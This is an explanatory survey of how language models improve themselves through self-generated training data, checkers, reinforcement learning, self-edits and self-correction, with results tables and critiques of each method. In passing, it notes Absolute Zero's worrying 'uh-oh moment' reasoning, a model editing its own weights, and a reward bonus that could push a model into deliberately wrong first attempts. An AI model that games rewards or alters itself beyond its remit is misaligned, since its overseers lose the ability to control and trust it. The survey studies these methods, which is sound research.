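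In rStar-Math, a solution is a path through a tree. At each point the solver proposes eight possible next steps, each consisting of a sentence and some Python code that carries it out. A program runs the code together with the code from all the earlier steps, and discards any candidate that crashes. This is a weak check, because code that adds two numbers it should have multiplied will run perfectly well. The final answers provide a stronger one. A finished path earns +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and every step on the path receives that score. When the search has to choose between steps, it takes the one with the highest value of

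Q(s) + c × √( ln N(parent) / N(s) )

where Q(s) is the average score of step s so far, N(s) is how often the search has tried it, N(parent) is how often it has tried the step before, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked, and the second favours steps that the search has seldom tried.

These averages are too noisy to use as exact scores for each step, but they separate good steps from bad ones. Guan and colleagues therefore trained the scorer on comparisons. For each point in a solution, they took the two best and two worst candidates and trained it to rate the best two above the worst two.

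They ran four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers, some of them written by GPT-4. In each round, they used a search to produce solutions, then used the best ones to train a new scorer and a new solver, with the solver starting from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B model. From the third round on, the scorer also guided the search. AIME is an invitational mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. The 2024 exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

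| Round | Training problems solved | MATH, solver alone | AIME, solver alone | MATH, with search and scorer | AIME, with search and scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 58.8% | 0.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 60% | 69.6% | 3.3% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 67% | 73.6% | 10.0% | 86.6% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 78% | 75.8% | 16.7% | 87.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 78.4% | 26.7% | 89.4% | 50.0% |

The final system scored 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME when it generated 64 solutions per problem and chose the best. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 85.5% and 44.6%.

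Guan and colleagues say they did this "without distillation from superior models", which seems inconsistent with their first round. The solutions in that round came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion weights that scored 75.3% on MATH, so the solver's rise from 58.8% to 69.6% came from learning from a stronger model. The later rise to 78.4% is better evidence of self-improvement, since the small models produced their own data from the second round on and ended up outscoring the large one. The fourth round had an extra advantage, though, because Guan and colleagues allowed up to 128 search attempts on problems that remained unsolved.

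Their ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, show that most of the improvement at test time came from the scorer. With the first-round solver held fixed, replacing the first-round scorer with the fourth-round one raised MATH accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. Also replacing the solver with its fourth-round version added another 2.4 points.

A second ablation fine-tuned the original model on different sets of solutions. Training on solutions from the tree search gave 78.4% on MATH. Training on solutions that the third-round solver wrote without a search gave 72.4% when they were picked at random from the correct ones, and 73.4% when a model judge picked the best. A third ablation compared scorers. One that judged only complete solutions reached 82.6%, one trained to predict the noisy averages reached 88.2%, and the one trained on comparisons reached 89.4%. The 82.6% is not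 quite comparable with the other two, because a scorer of complete solutions cannot guide a tree search and chose among finished answers instead.

### From filtered samples to reinforcement learning

The tree search did not catch on as a training method. In the same month as rStar-Math, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which lists both tree search and step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. General reasoning was hard to divide into steps, and a reliable scorer was hard to train. DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning with a checker and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

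GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated model then writes the next groups of answers.

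Several of rStar-Math's researchers made the same change. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a model with 14 billion weights to run Python code while it reasoned, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. After 510 updates, which took a week on 64 graphics processors, the model scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 79.8%. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of training as "the dominant paradigm" for reasoning models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as examples.

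These systems keep the core of STaR, in which the model learns from its own attempts and a checker judges them by their final answers. They also still filter, because when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that ignoring the questions with only wrong answers accounts for most of GRPO's lead over a plainer reinforcement learning algorithm.

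Faulty reasoning behind correct answers, a problem in STaR, also persisted in later work. Shang and colleagues found that under ordinary GRPO, 10% to 15% of the code calls in correctly answered solutions contained errors. They added another filter, generating more solutions than the training needed and keeping the cleanest of the correct ones.

Some developers still use the older loop as one stage of a longer process. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, partway through training R1, sampled solutions, selected the best and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including those solutions. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar stage to combine the skills of several specialised models, with mixed results.

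GRPO dropped the hints and the return to the original weights. It also learns from wrong answers and draws fresh samples throughout training, though researchers disagree about how much these two additions matter. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with training on correct answers only, drawing fresh samples throughout in both cases. GRPO averaged 56.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, and the best version of the simpler method averaged 56.1%. The simpler method learned faster at first, but its answers soon lost variety and GRPO overtook it.

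Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap. Chaudhry tested both methods on the same counting puzzles, with the same checker and a model with 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning on correct answers barely improved on the untrained model, and GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. However, fine-tuning drew all its samples from the original model before training began. When Chaudhry ran it for three rounds with new samples, it recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points that separated the two methods on one set of problems, while GRPO had refreshed its samples 300 times. Stale samples may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, but the studies also used different tasks and models, and Chaudhry tested only one task and one model.

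All of these methods need problems whose answers a program can check. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability", because many subjects have no agreed answers to check against. Even in mathematics and programming, people have to supply the problems unless the model generates them.

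## Models that write their own tasks, feedback and training data, from 2022

STaR and its successors trained models on a fixed set of problems, which a model can exhaust. A model can write new problems much faster than people can, but some will be broken or trivial, and others will have wrong answers. Researchers at Microsoft and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoided wrong answers by choosing problems whose solutions a computer can check without an answer key.

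### Programming puzzles

In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022) had models write programming puzzles. Each puzzle is a short Python function that returns "True" only when given a correct answer. For example, one puzzle written by OpenAI's code model Codex returns "True" if c + 50000 equals 174653, where c is the number given as an answer. A solution is a second function that produces an answer, and running the two together shows whether it is correct. Puzzles can be very hard, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

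The researchers prompt the model with a sample of human-written puzzles, without solutions, and it continues the list with new ones. A program removes duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial solutions, such as a whole number between −10 and 100. About half the puzzles fail this filter. The model then makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and a Python interpreter runs every attempt with a one-second time limit. The program keeps the shortest correct solutions, up to eight per puzzle, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these puzzles and solutions.

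They did this with three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open model, and also had Codex write a set of puzzles and solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-Neo on each set and tested it on 228 held-out puzzles written by humans. The table shows how many of these the largest GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights, solved at least once in 100 attempts.

| Training data | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| Human puzzles with 635 checked solutions from Codex | 10.5% |
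| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo with 125 million weights | 15.4% |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights | 18.9% |
| 1 million checked pairs from the same model | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

Training the model on its own puzzles nearly tripled its score. In the two Codex rows, both datasets had a million pairs, and checking them with the interpreter raised the score by 16.7 points. Unchecked data from the much stronger Codex was hardly better than the small model's own.

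Some of the gain probably came from training on the puzzle format. Data from the smallest GPT-Neo doubled the score of a model more than 20 times its size, and that data probably contained little programming knowledge that the larger model lacked. The human-written puzzles in the prompts also came from the same collection as the test puzzles, so people had still chosen the kind of problem the model trained on.

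There is some evidence that a model becomes better at writing puzzles after training on its own, which is what matters most for recursion. In the first round, the GPT-Neo models produced many invalid pairs, and the researchers collected only 25,000 from each model. After fine-tuning, the models produced valid pairs much faster, and the second round yielded a million from each. But test scores rose only modestly from the first round to the second, and the researchers stopped there because further rounds cost too much. Haluptzok and colleagues did this work as part of a Microsoft project to teach AI to devise better algorithms than human programmers do. The results, from two rounds with small models, were far from that goal.

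### Rewarding the model for useful tasks

The Microsoft loop kept every valid puzzle, whether or not the model could learn anything from it. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University and two partner institutions, added a reward for setting useful tasks. It uses reinforcement learning to train one model both to set tasks and to solve them.

Every task is built from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the 3, and must predict the 7. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the 7, and must find an input that produces it. In an induction task, it gets example inputs and outputs, and must write the program. Python runs the program to get the output, so the model can set itself a problem it can't yet solve and still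 have the correct answer.

To score a proposed task, the system has the solver try it several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the task-setter's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

Tasks that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues say that the rule favours tasks of moderate difficulty, although the formula gives its highest reward to a task the solver manages only once. They are right on average, however, because a very hard task will usually defeat the solver every time and earn zero. If the solver's true chance of success is q and it makes n attempts, the expected reward is

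(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this is highest when q is about 26%. The rule therefore pushes the task-setter towards problems the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, which have to become harder as the solver improves. To keep the tasks varied, the system also shows the task-setter some of its past tasks and prompts it to write different ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared Absolute Zero with models that had also gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, but had used tens of thousands of problems selected by people. Absolute Zero scored 1.8 points higher on average across mathematics and coding. Practising only on code also raised the average mathematics scores of two versions with 7 billion weights, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected coding problems improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average.

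Larger coding models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. This trend is much clearer than the one Google DeepMind reported for ReST-EM, though three sizes are too few to tell how far it continues.

The "zero" in the name means that the models practiced without human examples. But they had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code in pre-training, and people chose the three task types and wrote the reward rule. The practice also led one model, based on Meta's Llama 3.1, to occasionally produce reasoning that worried the researchers, who called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended work on safer training.

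Unlike the Microsoft loop, Absolute Zero directly rewards the task-setter for proposing tasks that the solver can learn from. It is therefore plausible that the task-setter becomes better at improving the solver. Measuring this would require swapping an early task-setter for a late one and comparing how much the same starting solver learns from each.

### Writing the training data and the settings

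In both systems the model wrote exercises, but people decided how to train on them. SEAL, which a group at MIT introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), gives the model some of that control too. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data D and settings H, such as how large each change to the weights should be. SEAL uses the self-edit in an inner and an outer step.

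The inner step fine-tunes the model on D with settings H:

new weights = update(old weights, D, H)

The system then tests the updated model on the task. The outer step uses ReST-EM to reward self-edits that led to a correct answer, so the model learns to write more self-edits like those. This gives the model practice in choosing what to study and how.

The MIT researchers tested SEAL on puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They trained a Llama model with only 1 billion weights on 11 puzzles. It wrote 15 self-edits for each, so every pass through the puzzles required fine-tuning and testing 165 versions of the model. On eight held-out puzzles, 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% for a model without the outer training. Without self-edits, the model solved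 none of the puzzles.

The difference between 20% and 72.5% is large, and it measures something close to an improver gain, because the outer step trains the model to write better changes to itself. A full swap test would also require applying both sets of self-edits to identical copies of one model. But the experiment was very small, with five self-edits for each of eight puzzles, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers also picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best training set-up they knew of, and SEAL still did worse than that set-up.

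In a second set of experiments, on learning facts, the model read a passage, wrote out what followed from it, trained on those notes, and then answered questions without seeing the passage. It answered more questions correctly after training on its own notes than after training on the passage alone. However, as it trained on more passages, it gradually became worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. This is catastrophic forgetting, a long-standing problem with neural networks in which changing the weights to store something new damages what they already stored. The outer step did nothing to prevent this because it rewarded each self-edit only for success on the current passage. A model meant to update itself indefinitely would need a way to avoid this forgetting.

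SEAL also restricts self-edits to supplying data and settings for an update procedure that people chose. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data or rewrites the scaffold.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) removed the training procedure. Liu gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. The model diagnosed its failures and edited the weights directly, without gradients. One edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points. The model tested its edits on practice problems and submitted only those that worked, and its accuracy rose throughout eight consecutive sessions. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself that had been solving almost nothing, restoring over 80%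 of the original accuracy on unseen image tasks. In one family of models, only the largest could do any of this, and the smaller ones made no edits or broke themselves.

A system could also become a better improver through ordinary training or changes to its scaffold, so Liu's description of self-rewriting as a "necessary step toward recursive self-improvement" is too strong. The eight sessions of rising accuracy also do not show that the model was getting better at editing, since a model whose editing ability stays the same can produce the same pattern.

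### Practice in virtual worlds

Many physical tasks are harder to check than code. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in 3D virtual worlds, mostly video games, and can talk about what it is doing. The researchers used Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to set tasks in an unfamiliar world and score the agent's attempts. The agent then trained on this experience, with no new human demonstrations.

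The researchers also tried this in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, and report that the agent improved there using only experience it had generated itself. Because one model produced the world and another produced the tasks and scores, people had to supply very little for each new environment. The researchers hope to use the same approach for robots eventually. The agent can currently remember only a short stretch of recent events because it has to respond quickly.

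The main weakness is the scoring. Python will not accept a wrong output as correct, but a model acting as judge may well score an agent as having picked up an axe when it only walked past one. This would train the agent to walk past axes instead of picking them up. A stronger agent would not correct the scoring errors, because its progress does not feed back into the model that sets and scores the tasks.

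### Apple's self-distillation

In April 2026 Apple researchers published *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, which describes a training method that uses no scores. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions whether they were right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems from 2025.

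*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* states that Apple's researchers used one solution per problem, ran no code and used no tests. They removed only empty replies and one-line stubs. Secondary accounts disagree about this filtering, and AI Productivity's *Apple Research* wrongly says that the model made several attempts at each problem and trained on the best, typically those that passed tests.

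Whether the model could learn from its own unchecked work depended on how the researchers sampled from it. If they had sampled in the plainest way, the training data would have matched what the model already did, and it would have learned essentially nothing.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each point it gives every possible token v a probability p(v). A setting called the temperature, T, changes these probabilities to

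p_T(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Temperatures above 1 make the options more equal. At 1.6, the temperature used to generate Qwen3-30B-Instruct's training data, an 80–20 choice becomes roughly 70–30. The sampling program then applied two cut-offs. It kept only the 20 most likely tokens, and from those it kept the smallest group that held 80% of the remaining probability. The training solutions were therefore more adventurous than usual but contained no very unlikely tokens.

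The researchers tried this on six models. The table gives the temperature at which each model generated its training data, the temperature at which it was later tested, and the share of problems it solved in a single attempt. LiveCodeBench v5 is a larger set of 374 earlier problems. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Temperature, training data / test | v6, before | v6, after | v5, before | v5, after |
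|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 / 0.9 | 42.4% | 55.3% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 / 1.1 | 34.0% | 41.5% | 34.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 / 0.7 | 12.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 / 1.0 | 69.1% | 74.4% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 / 0.7 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 / 0.7 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

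All six models improved on both sets, but the headline gain is by far the largest on v6, and the stronger thinking model barely improved on v5. The researchers searched for good sampling settings by testing Qwen3-30B-Instruct on v6 itself, so some of its 12.9-point gain there (about 17 problems) may come from settings that happen to suit those problems. Its 8.5-point gain on v5 is probably a better measure of its improvement.

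The researchers also tested whether a poor temperature setting for the original model could explain the gap. They ran that model at many temperatures without any training, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model was still 11.8 points ahead of the original's best score.

### Why unchecked samples help

The researchers base their explanation on two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right. After "if n ==", for example, the program needs a particular value. The model usually gives the highest probability to the right value, but it also gives a little to each of many wrong tokens. At a "fork", several continuations are reasonable, such as starting a function with a loop or with a recursive call. A low temperature prevents mistakes at locks but makes the model take the same branch every time it reaches a given fork. A high temperature lets it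 try other branches but causes more mistakes at locks. One temperature applies to the whole program, so any setting is a compromise between the two.

Training can treat the two kinds of position differently. Suppose S is the set of tokens that survive the cut-offs at some position. Up to a constant, the quantity that training minimises there is

−log P(S) + (1 − T) H + T × KL

Here P(S) is the total probability that the model gives to the surviving tokens, S. The first term is small when P(S) is close to one, so training moves probability away from all the other tokens. H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability within S. When T is above 1, the factor (1 − T) is negative, so training favours a more even spread. KL is a divergence of the kind used in the analysis of ReST-EM, and this term keeps the probabilities within S close to those of the original model. At a lock, only one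 or two tokens survive, and the first term has most of the effect. At a fork, several tokens survive and their probabilities become more equal. The model can then run at a higher temperature with fewer mistakes.

The researchers built a toy problem with one fork followed by three locks, where they could calculate the chance of success exactly. Training raised the best possible chance from 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64, to 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09. The real Qwen model changed in the same way, with less probability on unlikely tokens and more variety among the likely ones as the temperature rose. Its results are also consistent with this, as the share of hard v6 problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, a larger gain than for single attempts. Training a model on its own outputs often reduces variety, but here it seems to have increased useful variety.

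In one control, the researchers deliberately generated bad training data by raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 and removing the cut-offs. About 62% of the resulting samples contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish in several languages. Qwen3-30B-Instruct still improved from 42.4% to 48.1% after training on them, which is strong evidence that the method doesn't depend on the model having written correct solutions.

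This result is also hard to reconcile with the theory. According to the researchers' analysis, a model that perfectly fits samples taken without cut-offs should behave like the original model at a higher temperature. But the original never scored above 43.5% at any temperature they tried. Either the best temperature lay outside the range they tested, or the extra 4.6 points came from something the analysis leaves out, such as the trained model's imperfect fit to its data.

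The method also lowered smaller models' scores on some tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of writing shell commands, and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Llama's AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, largely because it had started answering mathematics questions with blocks of code. The two 30-billion-weight models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on such tests.

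Apple does not claim that this work is recursive. The researchers trained each model once, with settings that people chose, and they describe the result as bringing out ability the model already had, which fits the evidence. The method has no way to teach the model a fact or technique that was absent from its original weights, or to make the trained model better at generating data for another round.

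### Learning from failure

Apple's second paper on the subject, *RLTL;DR: Self-Improvement by Internalizing Self-Generated Feedback*, addresses tasks that a model almost never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker has almost nothing to reward on these tasks, and Apple explained in October 2026 that there may also be no stronger model or worked solution to learn from.

However, the checker often produces more information than a pass or a fail. When a patch fails, the test program may report that a function returned 4 instead of 3. In RLTL;DR, the model sees this output after each failed attempt and writes a single insight, a "TL;DR" (internet slang for a short summary). For example, it might write that the function counts the first item twice. The insight is included in the input for the next attempt, which should make that attempt more likely to succeed. Training then aims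 to build the lesson into the weights, so that the model eventually succeeds from the task description alone.

The insight serves much the same purpose as the hints in STaR, but RLTL;DR needs only a checker that gives informative output, not a known answer. One short insight is probably also easier for the model to learn from than a long transcript of errors.

Microsoft researchers have tested a closely related design in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. When writing the reflection, it can draw on a memory of earlier reflections that led to success. Training reinforces successful second attempts so that the model can later do without the reflection. The method improved on strong reinforcement learning baselines by up to 81% in complex multi-step environments and up to 11% on reasoning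 tasks with tools. These are best cases, but they suggest that written feedback helps most when a task has many steps and it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which step went wrong.

The reinforcement learning may not be necessary. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model only on its explanations of its past attempts, not on the actions themselves. The model's actions improve even though it is not given the explanations later.

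The title of Apple's RLTL;DR paper refers to self-improvement but doesn't use the word "recursive". Still, the design leaves more room for recursion than self-distillation does, because the model being trained also writes the insights, and a better model may write better ones. A swap test comparing the insights of an early and a late version of the model would show whether the insights improve.

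## What self-training can and cannot add

Most of the models in the last two sections trained on text they had written themselves, and it is not obvious why this should make a model better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that self-training alone cannot add information to a model. When self-training improves a model, therefore, either information has entered from outside, through an answer key, a Python interpreter or a video game, or the model already had the ability but used it unreliably, and training made it easier to use.

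### The generation-verification gap

A model without a checker can still learn from its own answers if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of this advantage the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right, then checks its own work and accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 24 points over its original accuracy of 40%. Training on the kept answers should move the model's accuracy towards 64%.

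More generally, let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers it accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

accuracy of kept answers = a t / (a t + (1 − a) f)

This exceeds a only if t exceeds f. A model that checks no better than chance accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If it accepts half of each, it keeps 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 40% are still right, and training on them does not favour right answers. With a perfect answer key, f is zero and every kept answer is right, which is why STaR and its successors gained so much from filtering.

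Song and colleagues add two conditions. The model's answers to a question must vary, or there is nothing to choose between, and the training must reproduce the quality of the kept answers.

The gap depends heavily on the task. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly, but its gap was under one point. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually has no other way to check it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing on sudoku because they couldn't do the checking, even though it is easy in principle.

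Repeating the process soon stops working. When Song and colleagues ran several rounds on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this did not take noticeably longer with larger models. The worked example suggests why. If each new check were independent of the earlier ones and just as good, accuracy would rise from 64% to 83% in the second round and 93% in the third. But if the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the 18 wrong answers that passed the first check will pass every later one, and further filtering will remove nothing. Song and colleagues also found that the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts fell over the rounds. They suspect that the model was rejecting rare correct answers and settling on wrong ones.

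### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, offer a theory of how a model can improve without outside feedback. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers it scores most highly. The score could be a majority vote, as in Google's 2022 work with PaLM, or the model's own rating of the answer. Their theorems use the simplest score, the log-probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

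A model may need training to produce its own most likely answer because it writes one token at a time. For example, a model might start with "A" 60% of the time and then have ten equally likely ways to continue, and start with "B" 40% of the time and then have only one. Greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, would start with "A" and reach an answer with a probability of 6%, although the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%. Finding the likeliest answer can be intractable, even though calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

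The main condition for sharpening is coverage. Write y* for the model's most likely answer to question x, and p for the original model's probabilities. The coverage coefficient is

C = average over questions of 1 / p(y* | x)

If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 2% on every question, C is 50. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and checks their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C. Filtering, or sampling many answers to each question and fine-tuning on the most likely one, comes close to this minimum. A good answer must therefore already be probable enough to appear in a feasible number of samples. Any particular long text is very improbable, so the paper also proves weaker versions of these results for answers that are nearly the most likely.

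Reinforcement learning can use the same score as a reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1 this squares the probabilities, so a 60–40 choice between two answers becomes 69–31. Like filtering, a basic version of the method needs coverage, but it also needs the most likely answer to be clearly more probable than the second. A version that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid depending on C, and for one simple class of models it needs exponentially fewer samples than filtering. Even then, the reward is the model's own probability, so exploring can find the answer the model rates highest but can't show whether it is right.

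To test whether likely answers are right, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from various models and picked the most likely one. On every dataset, this beat greedy decoding for at least one model, but it sometimes did worse, partly because short answers with little reasoning tend to have higher probabilities. Fine-tuning a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-mini, on the most likely answers improved its accuracy by 19% in relative terms on MATH, but by only 2% on grade-school problems. Apple's unfiltered self-distillation is a related test because it also used no outside feedback.

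### Whether models can correct themselves

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Google DeepMind researchers tested whether models could fix their own mistakes when asked to review their answers and answer again. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, because the request for a review often led it to switch from a correct option to another plausible one.

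Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Under that rule, a right answer can never become wrong, and even random guessing on the second attempt would raise the score. When the Google DeepMind group applied the rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K. The group also found that a debate among several copies of a model scored lower than a majority vote over the same number of answers, 83.0% against 88.2% with nine answers each.

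A year later the same laboratory published a training method, SCoRe, that did produce useful self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections was not enough. The model either learned to correct mistakes unlike the ones it made after training, or learned to give its best answer first and then leave it almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also had the second problem.

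SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a strong penalty to keep first attempts close to those of the original model, so the reward has to come from making better revisions. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

Each reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model gains α for fixing a wrong answer and loses α for making a right one wrong. If α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, which could encourage wrong first attempts. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first attempts improved. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the last two columns showing shares of all problems.

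| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, a second attempt lowered the model's score by 11.2 points; afterward, it raised the score by 4.4. Nearly all of this improvement, 14.4 of 15.6 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, SCoRe did more to help the model correct wrong answers. A second attempt added 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the untrained model, and the share of problems it fixed nearly doubled.

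The 2023 finding concerned models that had not been trained to correct themselves, so SCoRe does not refute it. SCoRe's training used an answer key, so information about which revisions were right still came from outside the model. More importantly for self-improvement, the model did not need the key after training. A model can learn to judge its own work from a checker's feedback, at least on problems like those in training. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of correction, so the results don't show whether a third attempt would help.

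### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

An answer key adds outside information, but it can only pick among answers the model has already produced. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning with a checker teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

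The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and then passed them, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems with one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

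Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 5.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the success rate on A to 90% but eliminates the rare solution to B, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the untrained models' scores over so many attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every k. This fits the data-processing argument, because the stronger model's solutions add outside information.

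The best replies came from experiments on tasks the original model could not do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, the range covered in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on problems longer than any in pre-training. Training on problems well inside or far beyond the model's range did not have this effect.

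The model also needs the component skills. In the same study, reinforcement learning carried skills over to a new kind of story when such stories made up 1% of the pre-training data, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When a model already had the separate skills, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them in ways the original model had not managed in up to 512 attempts. When the model lacked those skills, reinforcement learning only strengthened what it could already do.

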